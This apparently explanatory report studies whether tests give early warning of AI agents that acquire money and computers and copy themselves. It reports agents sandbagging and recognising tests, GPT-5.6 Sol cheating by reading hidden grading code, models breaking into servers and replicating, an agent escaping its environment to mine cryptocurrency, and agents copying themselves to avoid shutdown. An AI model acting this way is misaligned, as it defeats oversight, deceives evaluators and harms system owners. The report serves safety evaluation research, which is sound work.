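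At 80% reliability, agents manage much shorter tasks, which Naam calculates at only about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would imply.

Part of that gap exists because METR based its times on testers who were new to each task, while a company's own engineers know their code and can work up to ten times faster. METR's comparison may be the fairer one for a rogue agent, since an agent that has just reached an unfamiliar server doesn't know its surroundings either. But running a business for weeks takes high reliability, which is where the real-world figures lag most.

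The steepest gains have also come on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the recent acceleration to 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Developers train these models by rewarding correct answers, and the paper warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. METR's November update found that models remain weaker at judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. ARA needs both kinds of ability, because it is easy to check whether a server is running but may take months to find out whether a business plan will pay off.

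### When the speed itself changes

Extrapolating an exponential trend means assuming that the doubling time stays constant. If AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI, the doubling time should shrink, and progress will be faster than the extrapolated trend.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for this effect and published their findings on 5 November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that they attributed most of the near-doubling in the company's pace of progress to help from AI models. The uncertainty is large, and Zvi gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The low end would shorten a doubling time of four months to about three months, and the high end would shorten it to six weeks. In the earlier example, the lead time fell to zero at a doubling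 time of two months, which is in the middle of that range.

According to Naam, however, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that greater spending and other inputs explain much of this acceleration, and they leave open how much AI contributed. The cause matters for extrapolation because spending can't keep growing at the same pace forever, whereas a feedback loop could speed up further.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these readings is right. By Zvi's account, someone who looks only at released models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, saying it could help competitors speed up their research.

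## How far tests understate what a model can do

A trend line through test scores predicts only future scores, so if the tests bring out just part of what models can do, even a correct forecast understates their true horizon. The earlier calculation of lead time allowed for this by assuming that a model's true horizon is 1.5 times the measured one. Measurements of the gap range from almost nothing to a factor of seven, partly because evaluators put very different amounts of effort into elicitation.

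### Training, prompts and tools

The ARA pilot study contains an early example. Kinniment and colleagues tested both a pre-release version of GPT-4 and the released version, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be more helpful and less harmful. The released version completed a few more tasks, although OpenAI hadn't been training it for ARA. The early version could also take in much less text at once, which may explain some of the difference.

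In METR's 2024 experiments, described earlier, OpenAI's later training raised GPT-4's success rate from 5% for the raw model to about 30%, and METR's own improvements raised it to 38%. With the same model, two open-source agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, so a poor setup can also make a model seem less capable than it is.

The 5% figure is probably too low, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. METR also chose some of the tasks because a similar agent could do them, which exaggerates the differences.

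In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measure such gains in a common unit, the "compute-equivalent gain". This is how many times as much computing power it would take to train a model to do as well without the improvement. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, and teaching one to use a web browser gave a gain of more than 13 on a set of factual questions. Most of the techniques they reviewed gave a gain of more than 5, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

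Anthropic's 2023 policy aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. If someone discovered a technique after the test that was equivalent to five times the effective compute, it would use up about nine tenths of that buffer, measured in doublings. Two such techniques would put a model well past the danger threshold if their gains multiplied fully.

But a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Learning to use a calculator, for example, won't help an agent rent a server. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single figure. Since then, developers have built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so an outsider can no longer get those gains by adding them.

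### More computation for each task

In METR's 2024 experiments, agents stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Recent models keep improving far beyond that. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with Irregular, another evaluator of hacking ability, in which recent models benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. When the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million, agents solved a further 8% or so of AISI's tasks.

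According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lifts the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. If horizons double every four months, that sevenfold increase equals about 11 months of progress. The fourfold buffer in the earlier calculation covers only eight months, so an evaluator who used the lower limit would raise the alarm after the model had passed the danger threshold.

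The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the direction of the effect. In May 2026, the longest task in AISI's suite took an expert 12 hours, so the estimate depends on extrapolating a curve beyond the longest task.

A low limit also makes progress look slower. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper with the higher limit, because newer models gain more from extra computation. The 4.7-month doubling time in the previous section came from tests with the lower limit. If true horizons were growing 60% faster than that, the ratio of true to measured horizons would nearly triple in a year. A safety margin that was adequate at the start of the year could be far too small by the end.

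AISI found that the computation an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a task takes a skilled human. A minute of human work corresponds to thousands of tokens, an hour to millions and a week to billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are the most relevant to ARA. For example, no model with a limit below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

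A government or a large developer could still afford better tests. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $60 per 50 million tokens, a billion tokens would cost about $1,200, so ten attempts at each of 50 week-long tasks, using a billion tokens per attempt, would cost about $600,000.

In its 2024 protocol, METR already advised evaluators to let an agent spend at least twice what a human would be paid for the task. If an expert earns $100 an hour, an agent should get at least $400 for a two-hour task. A limit of 2.5 million tokens would let it spend about $3, even at the upper end of AISI's costs.

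Extra computation may help models more with hacking than with most other tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five other benchmarks. They raised the token limit above the highest in common use and let models submit up to 999 answers to each problem. The table gives the average gains in points. The effects in its two columns overlap, so one can't add them together.

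| Benchmark | Subject | Gain from a higher token limit | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks by typed command | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 0.3 | 14.2 |

Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because evaluators already allowed up to 7 million tokens on one and 16 million on the other. When AISI started from 1 million tokens, a tenfold increase improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. The size of the gap therefore depends on the evaluators' original limit.

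How much extra computation helps also depends on whether the agent can tell that it has failed. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly raised its score by 25 points when the researchers told it whether each answer was right, but by only 9 when they didn't. This suggests that tests with low limits understate some parts of ARA more than others. An agent installing a copy of itself can check whether the copy runs and try again if it doesn't. Extra computation probably helps less with running a business, because the agent may wait weeks to learn that its plan was bad.

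An ability that appears only at great expense is also less useful to an agent that has to cover its own costs. Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an agent spends $50 on each attempt at a scam and succeeds one time in ten, each success costs $500 on average. The agent can't support itself that way unless a successful scam brings in more than $500. A developer's internal agents don't have to support themselves, so for them the score at a high limit is the better guide.

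### Improvements after the test

Even a careful test can become outdated before anyone trains a new model. As noted earlier, new scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on hacking problems from 5% to 71%, which shows how much outsiders can sometimes improve a model. Developers also keep improving their own models. McFadyen and colleagues describe the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview as the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

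Falling prices have a similar effect, because an attempt that is too expensive for most people today may be cheap next year. A group of agents could also do better than any single model by using the best model for each task, since AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

### Models that hold back or recognize a test

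The gaps described so far arise even when a model does its best. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To fail tests but still work well for its users, a model usually has to recognize when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study with OpenAI, compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 2% of the early version's responses and 20.6% of the late version's.

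Apollo Research also showed that reasoning about being evaluated made OpenAI's o3 take fewer covert actions, such as lying or sabotaging its work. A test of propensity can therefore make such a model look safer than it is. Further training against covert actions cut o3's rate from 13% to 0.4%, but it also roughly doubled how often the model mentioned being evaluated, so some of the improvement may have occurred only because the model recognized the tests.

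The evidence is less alarming, however, for tests of ability, which include ARA tests. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that the rise to 20.6% occurred in tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In tests of ability, mentions of being in an alignment test stayed at zero throughout the run. But broader reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the work increased in both kinds of test.

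OpenAI also tested whether models would sandbag when told that scoring above a certain level would block their release. Late in the experimental run, the model misbehaved in 1.7% of responses, and the final o3 did so in 10.8%. The model's reasoning about being evaluated increased over the run in this test, but not when the researchers said that a score *below* that level would block release.

If a model deliberately failed a random 10.8% of its attempts, a true success rate of 80% would appear as 71%. This error is small compared with a sevenfold difference in horizon. But a model could instead fail only the tasks that count toward a danger threshold, and evaluators would learn little about this from averages over many tests. An ordinary ARA task doesn't include the consequences of a high score, although a model could learn them from the safety policies that developers publish.

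Results from 2026 suggest that models' written reasoning shows only part of their awareness of being tested. According to an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 4a*, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of behavioral tests. This estimate draws on the model's internal activity as well as what it wrote. Anthropic says its later Mythos 5 also shows significant awareness of being tested and doesn't always express it in words.

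*EvalDetectBench* (2026) therefore treats the rate of written mentions as a lower bound on how often models recognize tests. It cites an earlier benchmark that asked nine frontier models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On agent tasks, the score reached 0.95, meaning that the model, given one transcript of each kind, would rate the test as more test-like 95% of the time. ARA tests are agent tasks, so evaluators should assume that a frontier model can often recognize them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six models with public weights also distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones internally.

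A rise in written mentions of being tested can also overstate a model's awareness of tests. Mythos Preview made about 30% more of these mentions than Claude Opus 4.6, but according to *Evaluation Awareness*, another summary of Anthropic's findings, this was mostly because it refused more requests and worded its refusals differently.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* recounts that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. No comparable case has shown that a model hid an ability to acquire resources, but nobody has measured how much awareness of being tested lowers scores on ARA tests.

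### One model, three horizons

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got three very different estimates from the same runs. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests that would grade its work.

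These are the estimates that METR (2026) published:

| How METR counted runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks. That is about 24 times the lowest estimate, a gap that represents about 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Two of the three methods give estimates that would have triggered an alert set at 40 hours.

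In a hypothetical test, an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves one honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on six. Its success rate is 10% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 25% if they exclude those runs and 70% if they count cheating as success. A time horizon magnifies such differences when they occur on the longest tasks, because those tasks determine where the fitted curve falls.

Evaluators want to know how often the agent would have succeeded if it couldn't cheat, and none of the three methods measures this. Counting cheating as failure understates the agent's ability if it could have done the tasks properly. Counting it as success gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. Excluding runs with cheating left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

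Some of the cheating is also evidence of ability. A rogue agent has no reason to respect the rules of a task, and finding hidden files is useful for breaking into computers. But real businesses and servers don't keep an answer key, so an exploit that gets full marks in a test may be useless outside it.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI, the model's developer, supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it wasn't based on the graded test.

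METR was partly reassured about the cheating because OpenAI had noticed and reported similar behavior. But METR warned that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

### Scores that are too high

Tests can overstate a model's ability when evaluators count an exploit as a success or use tasks whose answers the model saw in training. METR's protocol guards against the second problem partly by keeping some tasks private for the final test.

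Giving agents many attempts can also overstate their ability. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's answers was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. An agent working alone has to choose which of its answers to use, so the best of many attempts is a fair measure only where the agent can check its answers.

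Overstating a model's ability is the less dangerous error for an early-warning test, since it produces a false alarm rather than a missed danger. But it doesn't cancel out understatement. A model might memorize the easy tasks and run out of tokens on the hard ones, so its average score could look plausible while overstating its ability on the easy tasks and understating it on the hard ones. If each new model also cheats more than the last and evaluators don't notice, progress will look faster than it is.

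### How much the remedies recover

The best-measured way to reduce understatement is to allow more tokens for each attempt. In AISI's hacking tests, this raised the horizon sevenfold, but the results may still have understated what the models could do. AISI expected performance on its simulated networks to keep improving beyond its limit of 100 million tokens. It now wants to define a minimum token limit by checking whether the hardest task a model can solve has stopped getting harder as the limit rises.

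The evidence for fine-tuning on practice tasks is much weaker. In METR's protocol, evaluators improve the agent on one set of tasks and then test it on another. They have improved it enough when another team could no longer raise the test score quickly and predictably. GPT-4's 26-point gain shows how much training can matter, but it came from OpenAI's general training. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's limited service and didn't report a separate gain from practice tasks. McFadyen and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so their study can't show how much it would add to a recent model.

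Developers' promises on this point are also hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's commitment to use fine-tuning, groups of cooperating agents and whatever tools work best, with as much effort as a likely attacker could put in. The review gives this commitment a fairly good grade of 75%, but calls for more detail on how much computing power the developer would use for fine-tuning and what resources it assumes attackers have.

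Reading failed runs can reveal a broken tool, a badly worded task or an agent that ran out of tokens just before finishing. METR recommends reading them but doesn't say how much this raises scores. Evaluators also need to examine successful runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure lowered the estimate from over 270 hours to 11.3 hours.

A margin can allow for ability that the other remedies miss, though it doesn't reveal that ability. Davidson and colleagues recommended one in 2023 because of gains that might come after a test. The size needed depends heavily on how well evaluators have applied the other remedies. The earlier calculation assumed that horizons double every four months and that tests are run every three. On those assumptions, a 7-fold margin would give six months of notice if tests understated the horizon by a factor of 1.5. If they understate it by a factor of 7,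 as AISI's lower token limit did, the margin has to be 33-fold. For a danger threshold at 80-hour tasks, that would put the alarm at about 2.4 hours, a level that frontier models have already passed.

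## What tests of 2025 and 2026 found about obtaining money and computers

Tests can also make an agent look closer to ARA than it is, because researchers usually remove some of the obstacles it would meet outside the laboratory. Since 2025, several groups have reported AI systems copying themselves to other machines. Whether these results are already a warning of dangerous AI depends largely on what the researchers supplied and what the agent had to do itself.

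### Copying onto an open machine

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the first of these studies to attract wide notice. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) connected 32 language models to the same scaffolding and told each system to replicate itself, without explaining how. Each system had ten tries, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once.

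The agent had to log in to a target machine, transfer its weights and code, install any missing software, and start the model and the agent program around it. An attempt succeeded if the copy ran independently and answered queries. All the models had public weights, because an agent that reaches its model over the internet can't copy the model. It could copy only the agent program, and both the original and the copy would stop if the developer shut the model down.

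Larger models succeeded more often, from 10% of the time for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. No model that averaged below 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability, succeeded, but ten tries per model are too few to establish a threshold. A model with a true success rate of 10% fails ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so some of the other 21 systems could probably replicate occasionally too.

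Pan and colleagues at Fudan contrast their result with reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested models that ranked higher on public leaderboards and found little risk of replication. Elicitation may explain part of the difference, because the Fudan scaffolding made the model plan three steps ahead, but the tasks also differed. GPT-4o failed all 100 trials on tasks such as loading a model onto a rented cloud account, whereas the Fudan agents copied themselves to a machine they were allowed to use. Weaker models could therefore pass Fudan's test of replication as a whole while stronger ones failed tests of individual steps, because Fudan's test omitted some of the hardest steps.

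Pan and colleagues argue that their task is the more serious one because a full copy can copy itself again. That is true, but an agent that can spread only to machines it already has access to soon runs out of new machines to copy itself to.

### Adding the break-in

Air and colleagues, who work with the safety group Palisade Research, made the agent break into the target first. Their headline result, mentioned earlier, is that the share of runs that left a working copy rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. The results for each stage are more useful for judging whether anyone could have seen this coming:

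| Share of runs that reached each stage | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took full control of the server | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Copied the weights to it | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Started the program that runs the model | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Left a copy that answered queries | 6% | 16% | 81% |

Between the first two models, the share of runs that reached the second-to-last stage rose from 11% to 70%, while the final score rose by only ten points. The final score alone might suggest that reliable copying was far off. An evaluator who also had the stage figures in November 2025 would have known that only the last stage was still holding the agent back, three months before Opus 4.6 mostly got past it.

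This is good evidence for graded tests, though the warning is visible only in hindsight because Air and colleagues published all the results together in May 2026.

Scores on the whole task gave less warning. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, left no working copies in 85 runs, which suggests a true success rate below about 3.5%. Four months later, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs.

These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it succeeded in only 15% of all runs. The refusals are weak evidence about ability, because models often complied when the researchers presented the task as a hacking competition.

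Copies of copies succeeded less often. Qwen3.5-122B, the largest of the open-weight models that Air and colleagues tested, succeeded in 19% of runs against the first server, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. If every copy had only one try, about one chain in 1,000 would get through all three. The chain from Canada to India shows that a smaller model can complete such a chain, but it doesn't show how often one would succeed.

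A second group, led from the University of Toronto, built a computer worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself) around an open-weight model that runs on one data-center chip. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that the worm found about 80% of the weaknesses in its environment, exploited about 53% of those, and copied itself in 88% of the cases where it got in. Multiplying these gives an overall success rate of about 37%. The researchers wrote helper tools for the copying, so the 88% partly measures their programming.

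When one copy of the model fails to break into a machine, another can try a different approach. If the attempts were independent, three of them would raise a 37% chance of success to 75%. In practice, some machines will withstand every approach the model can generate, and repeated attempts give defenders more chances to notice the attack.

### Has the alarm sounded?

Anthropic's 2023 rule counted one success in ten tries as a pass. Under that rule, Opus 4, which succeeded in 6% of tries, would have had a 44% chance of passing the Palisade task in May 2025. Opus 4.6 would almost certainly pass it. If the other tasks on the list had been like this one, the rule would have triggered a warning by February 2026 at the latest.

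That alarm would have concerned only copying onto badly defended servers, which is one part of ARA, but it would still have been a correct early warning. Developers can no longer argue that their models are safe because the models can't install a copy of a model on a machine they have broken into. Developers now have to argue that agents can't find enough suitable machines, can't keep control of them or can't pay for them.

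### Fifteen television boxes

The servers in the Palisade experiment had chips that few machines on the internet have. Anthropic's study of 12 October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, examined whether a model could use cheap household devices instead. It combined several separate experiments.

In one of them, described in Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, the researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model among them. The model ran, but it produced only 0.39 tokens per second, so it would take about a month to write a million tokens. AISI found that hacking tasks that take a skilled human an hour require millions of tokens, though that count includes text the model only reads, which it processes faster.

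The experiment on spreading used eight virtual devices rather than the TV boxes. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from China, had to reach each device and get a model running there. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other, but it installed a smaller model rather than a copy of itself. Switching off GLM-5.2 would presumably have stopped the spread, since small models still struggled with the full sequence of steps.

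The virtual devices were also easy to break into. GLM-5.2 got in through a debugging port that required no authentication, according to the Czech article *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* on Centrum.cz.

A third experiment tested adaptation, the part of ARA that the other studies mostly omit. A model with 9 billion parameters had to set up the software for running a model on nine types of unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that when each attempt began with notes from earlier ones, the same model's success rate rose from 45% to as much as 84% by the fifth generation. An evaluator who tests only an agent without such notes would therefore underestimate what successive copies that pass them on could do.

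Anthropic estimated how much computing power a network of hijacked devices could gather. A network the size of Kimwolf, a real one made up of TV boxes and similar devices, could hold about 133,000 copies of a small model. Together, the copies would have at most the computing power of about 40 H100s, a common data-center chip. At the prices Air and colleagues give, renting those chips would cost $100 to $160 an hour.

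A population that started with one copy would need 17 doublings to reach that size. Anthropic expects each doubling to take days. At three days each, 17 doublings would take about seven weeks. The network would be hard to shut down but poorly suited to competing with a leading developer.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

Anthropic predicted that if small models kept improving at their historical rate, then by the end of 2026 they would match the ability it had tested. It said small models that spread by carrying their own weights might be possible soon after.

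Even if the prediction is right, a small model that matches GLM-5.2 by New Year may not be able to spread through people's homes as the headlines suggest. GLM-5.2 completed the sequence in simplified tests, with some security steps removed, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic itself stressed it had not shown autonomous spread across real household devices.

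A small model had already reached this milestone on suitable servers. The Qwen model that went from Canada to India in the Palisade experiment has 27 billion parameters, and it copied its own weights each time. The forecast concerns something similar on much weaker hardware.

Outside experts mostly agreed that self-replicating models are coming but disputed the details. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests models for AI developers and governments, told Engadget that he would have predicted the summer of 2027, but that Anthropic may know more than he does. Georgia Tech professor Michael Bailey also expects self-replicating models, but he called Anthropic's framing "somewhat of a misnomer" because the model was split across devices. He thinks a real AI botnet would more likely install on each device a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network.

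Bailey's objection also affects how reliably the model could run. If a model needs all 15 boxes and each has a 95% chance of staying online for a day, the whole model stays online that day only 46% of the time. The agent would have to keep spare boxes or keep repairing itself. Alternatively, it could follow Bailey's design and run the model on a few stronger machines, but defenders could then look for those.

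Joshua Saxe, who formerly worked on AI security at Meta, worries more about complacency. According to Arab48's Arabic report *أنثروبيك" تحذّر من ديدان ذكاء اصطناعي قادرة على الانتشار عبر الأجهزة الذكية* (2026), he said that AI worms deserve as much attention as conventional cyberattacks and that some people in security aren't taking them seriously enough. His view is compatible with Bailey's, since defenders can prepare for a threat without agreeing on when it will arrive or what to call it.

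No result published since October appears to have settled whether the forecast is on course.

### What the tests took away

Each study removed a different set of obstacles:

| Obstacle in the real world | What the researchers did about it |
|---|---|
| Finding a machine | Air and colleagues named the target in the prompt |
| Getting in | Pan and colleagues gave the agent access; Air and colleagues planted one weakness and stored login details behind it; Anthropic left a port open |
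| Having the right hardware | Pan and colleagues and Air and colleagues supplied machines able to run the model |
| Moving the weights unnoticed | Nobody was watching for the transfer |
| Passing identity checks and paying | No agent had to rent anything |
| Keeping a copy alive | A copy counted as soon as it answered a query |

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert, compared the Palisade targets to "soft jelly" and doubted that the agents would get far in a company with even moderate monitoring. According to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he also said that sending 100 gigabytes of files through a company's network after every break-in would be very conspicuous.

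This objection is persuasive for an ordinary office network, but the agent needs machines with powerful chips, and large transfers of weights are routine on networks where people run AI models. Some agents in the experiment also downloaded the weights from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it, which would look even more like normal work. Smaller models also need smaller files, so the objection should weaken over time.

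Palisade also built a simulator to estimate how fast a model could copy itself without the obstacles missing from the experiment. It uses the experiment's success rates and copying times and assumes an unlimited supply of equally weak targets. In the simulation, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. The number of copies doubled about every 53 minutes, whereas Anthropic estimated that doubling would take days on household devices. Palisade presented the 13,000 copies as an upper limit.

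A rough calculation gives a better idea of which obstacles matter most. Suppose, as before, that a stolen machine lasts ten days, so each copy must make one more in that time to keep the population steady. Suppose also that the agent makes one attempt after another. An attempt on a server takes about an hour. On weak household hardware, the setup alone took 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model in Anthropic's tests and up to 150 hours for the larger one.

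| Time for one attempt | Attempts in 10 days | Success rate needed to keep numbers steady |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 240 | 0.4% |
| 28 hours | 8.6 | 12% |
| 51 hours | 4.7 | 21% |
| 150 hours | 1.6 | 63% |

An agent could therefore spread across servers with a success rate far below Opus 4.6's 81%. Even if defenses stopped 99% of attempts, each copy would make 2.4 more, provided that the agent kept finding new targets and failed attempts didn't expose it. Nobody has tested either condition at scale. If failed break-ins led defenders to the machine within a day, the agent would need a success rate of about 4%, ten times what it would need otherwise.

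An agent that hijacks slow household devices needs a much higher success rate, but it may keep control of them for much longer than ten days. Owners of hijacked TV boxes often don't notice anything wrong. If the agent kept control of each device for 100 days, the required rates in the last three rows would be ten times lower.

In AISI's original set of 20 groups of replication tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of them. That standard requires a success rate of only about 7% per try. An agent can easily retry a failed installation, but a real cloud provider could ban it after ten failed attempts to prove its identity or to pay with a suspicious card.

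AISI accordingly does not claim that an agent that passes every component could replicate from start to finish.

### Earning money

Evaluators have done much more to measure whether agents can take over computers than whether they can earn money. The best-known test of earning money is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and the safety firm Andon Labs had a Claude agent, nicknamed Claudius, run vending machines in Anthropic's offices. Employees asked for products in a chat program, and Claudius negotiated prices, found suppliers and placed orders.

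The business went badly at first. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the experiment, told CBS News in *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* that it had "lost quite a bit of money" because employees kept scamming it. One employee got $200 out of Claudius by claiming that it had already promised him a discount. The researchers responded by adding a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and agree prices with Claudius.

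Claudius also had help that a rogue agent wouldn't have. People reviewed its purchase requests, stepped in when it got stuck and stocked the machines. It didn't have to find customers, hide its identity or open a bank account under a false name. Its losses are therefore fairly strong evidence that this agent couldn't have supported itself by shopkeeping at the time. They are weaker evidence about later models, or about crimes that don't involve running a shop.

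Agents can do work that is worth more than it costs. Clark reports on MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI and METR in which an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 completed one such task in 14 hours for $251, and the testers estimated that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. At $100 an hour, even two 40-hour weeks would cost $8,000, about 32 times as much.

But nobody was offering $8,000 for that program. To turn the skill into income, an agent has to find someone who wants the work, win their trust, understand an unclear request and get paid. Claudius mostly failed at dealing with people who wanted to take advantage of it, and being better at programming would not necessarily have helped.

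An agent can make money without customers by mining cryptocurrency, which converts computing power directly into money. In December 2025, researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Mining is profitable only if the coins are worth more than the rent on the computers, unless the agent steals the computers and has no rent to pay.

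Rising prices for computing power may widen this difference between renting and stealing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument Clark summarizes, calculates that an H100 able to do the work of a human software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price. If he is right, an agent that rents chips will pay more as its abilities grow, because every company with a similar model will bid for the same chips. The higher price would also make each theft more valuable to an agent that steals them.

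### Does earning lag behind hacking?

So far, earning money does seem to lag behind taking over computers. By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 could take over a weakly secured server every time. Later that year, Claudius was losing money to office pranks. This fits the pattern described earlier, that models improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check.

Part of the apparent lag, however, may reflect how the researchers designed the tests. Project Vend included opponents, whereas the hacking tests used servers with one planted weakness and no defenders. An equivalent shop would have only honest customers who pay the asking price. Claudius might have made money in such a shop, and Opus 4 would probably have done much worse against a well-defended company.

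To measure the lag properly, evaluators would need to run both kinds of test at matched levels of difficulty and report both results in dollars, since an agent that gains $2 an hour by earning or hacking can pay for the same growth. The earning result would be income minus all costs, including the time of any humans who help. The hacking result would be the rental value of the computers the agent captures, minus the cost of its failed attempts.

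### Who would start it

An ability shown in tests becomes a real danger only if somebody tells an agent to spread or an agent decides to by itself. The evidence that agents decide to by themselves is mixed. Pan and colleagues report runs in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without instructions. Air and colleagues cite another study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when under pressure and given access to a cluster of machines. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to 2025, even though the models' ability rose sharply.

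People are the more obvious danger, since criminals and governments already release worms and have reasons to want better ones. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts about the damage to expect if the ability to make such worms became widely available. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small and the experts were very uncertain, but their estimates suggest that widely available replication would be costly even if no agent ever escaped on its own.

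A criminal can also remove several of the obstacles in the table by paying the first month's rent, passing an identity check and supplying a list of vulnerable machines. An agent with such a partner may need far less ability than ARA requires.

### Notice from the open-weight delay

Whether people can get such an agent depends on who controls the model. A developer that keeps the weights private can monitor customers, block accounts and switch the model off, but none of this works once the weights are public. Canal says there is no robust way to build safeguards into an open-weight model, and that "basically any strategy you Google" will remove the existing ones.

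Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones by about four months. Tests of closed models can therefore show, some months ahead, what anyone will be able to download.

The delay adds to the lead time calculated earlier for a fourfold buffer. These are the results with a four-month delay:

| Doubling time | Notice before a closed model reaches the danger threshold | Notice before an open-weight model does |
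|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.9 months | 10.9 months |
| 4 months | 2.7 months | 6.7 months |
| 89 days | 1.1 months | 5.1 months |

If protection takes six months, the delay makes the warning in the middle row timely instead of late, but the warning in the last row is still about a month late. If there is no buffer and evaluators raise the alarm only after a closed model has become dangerous, the total notice is four months minus the detection lag.

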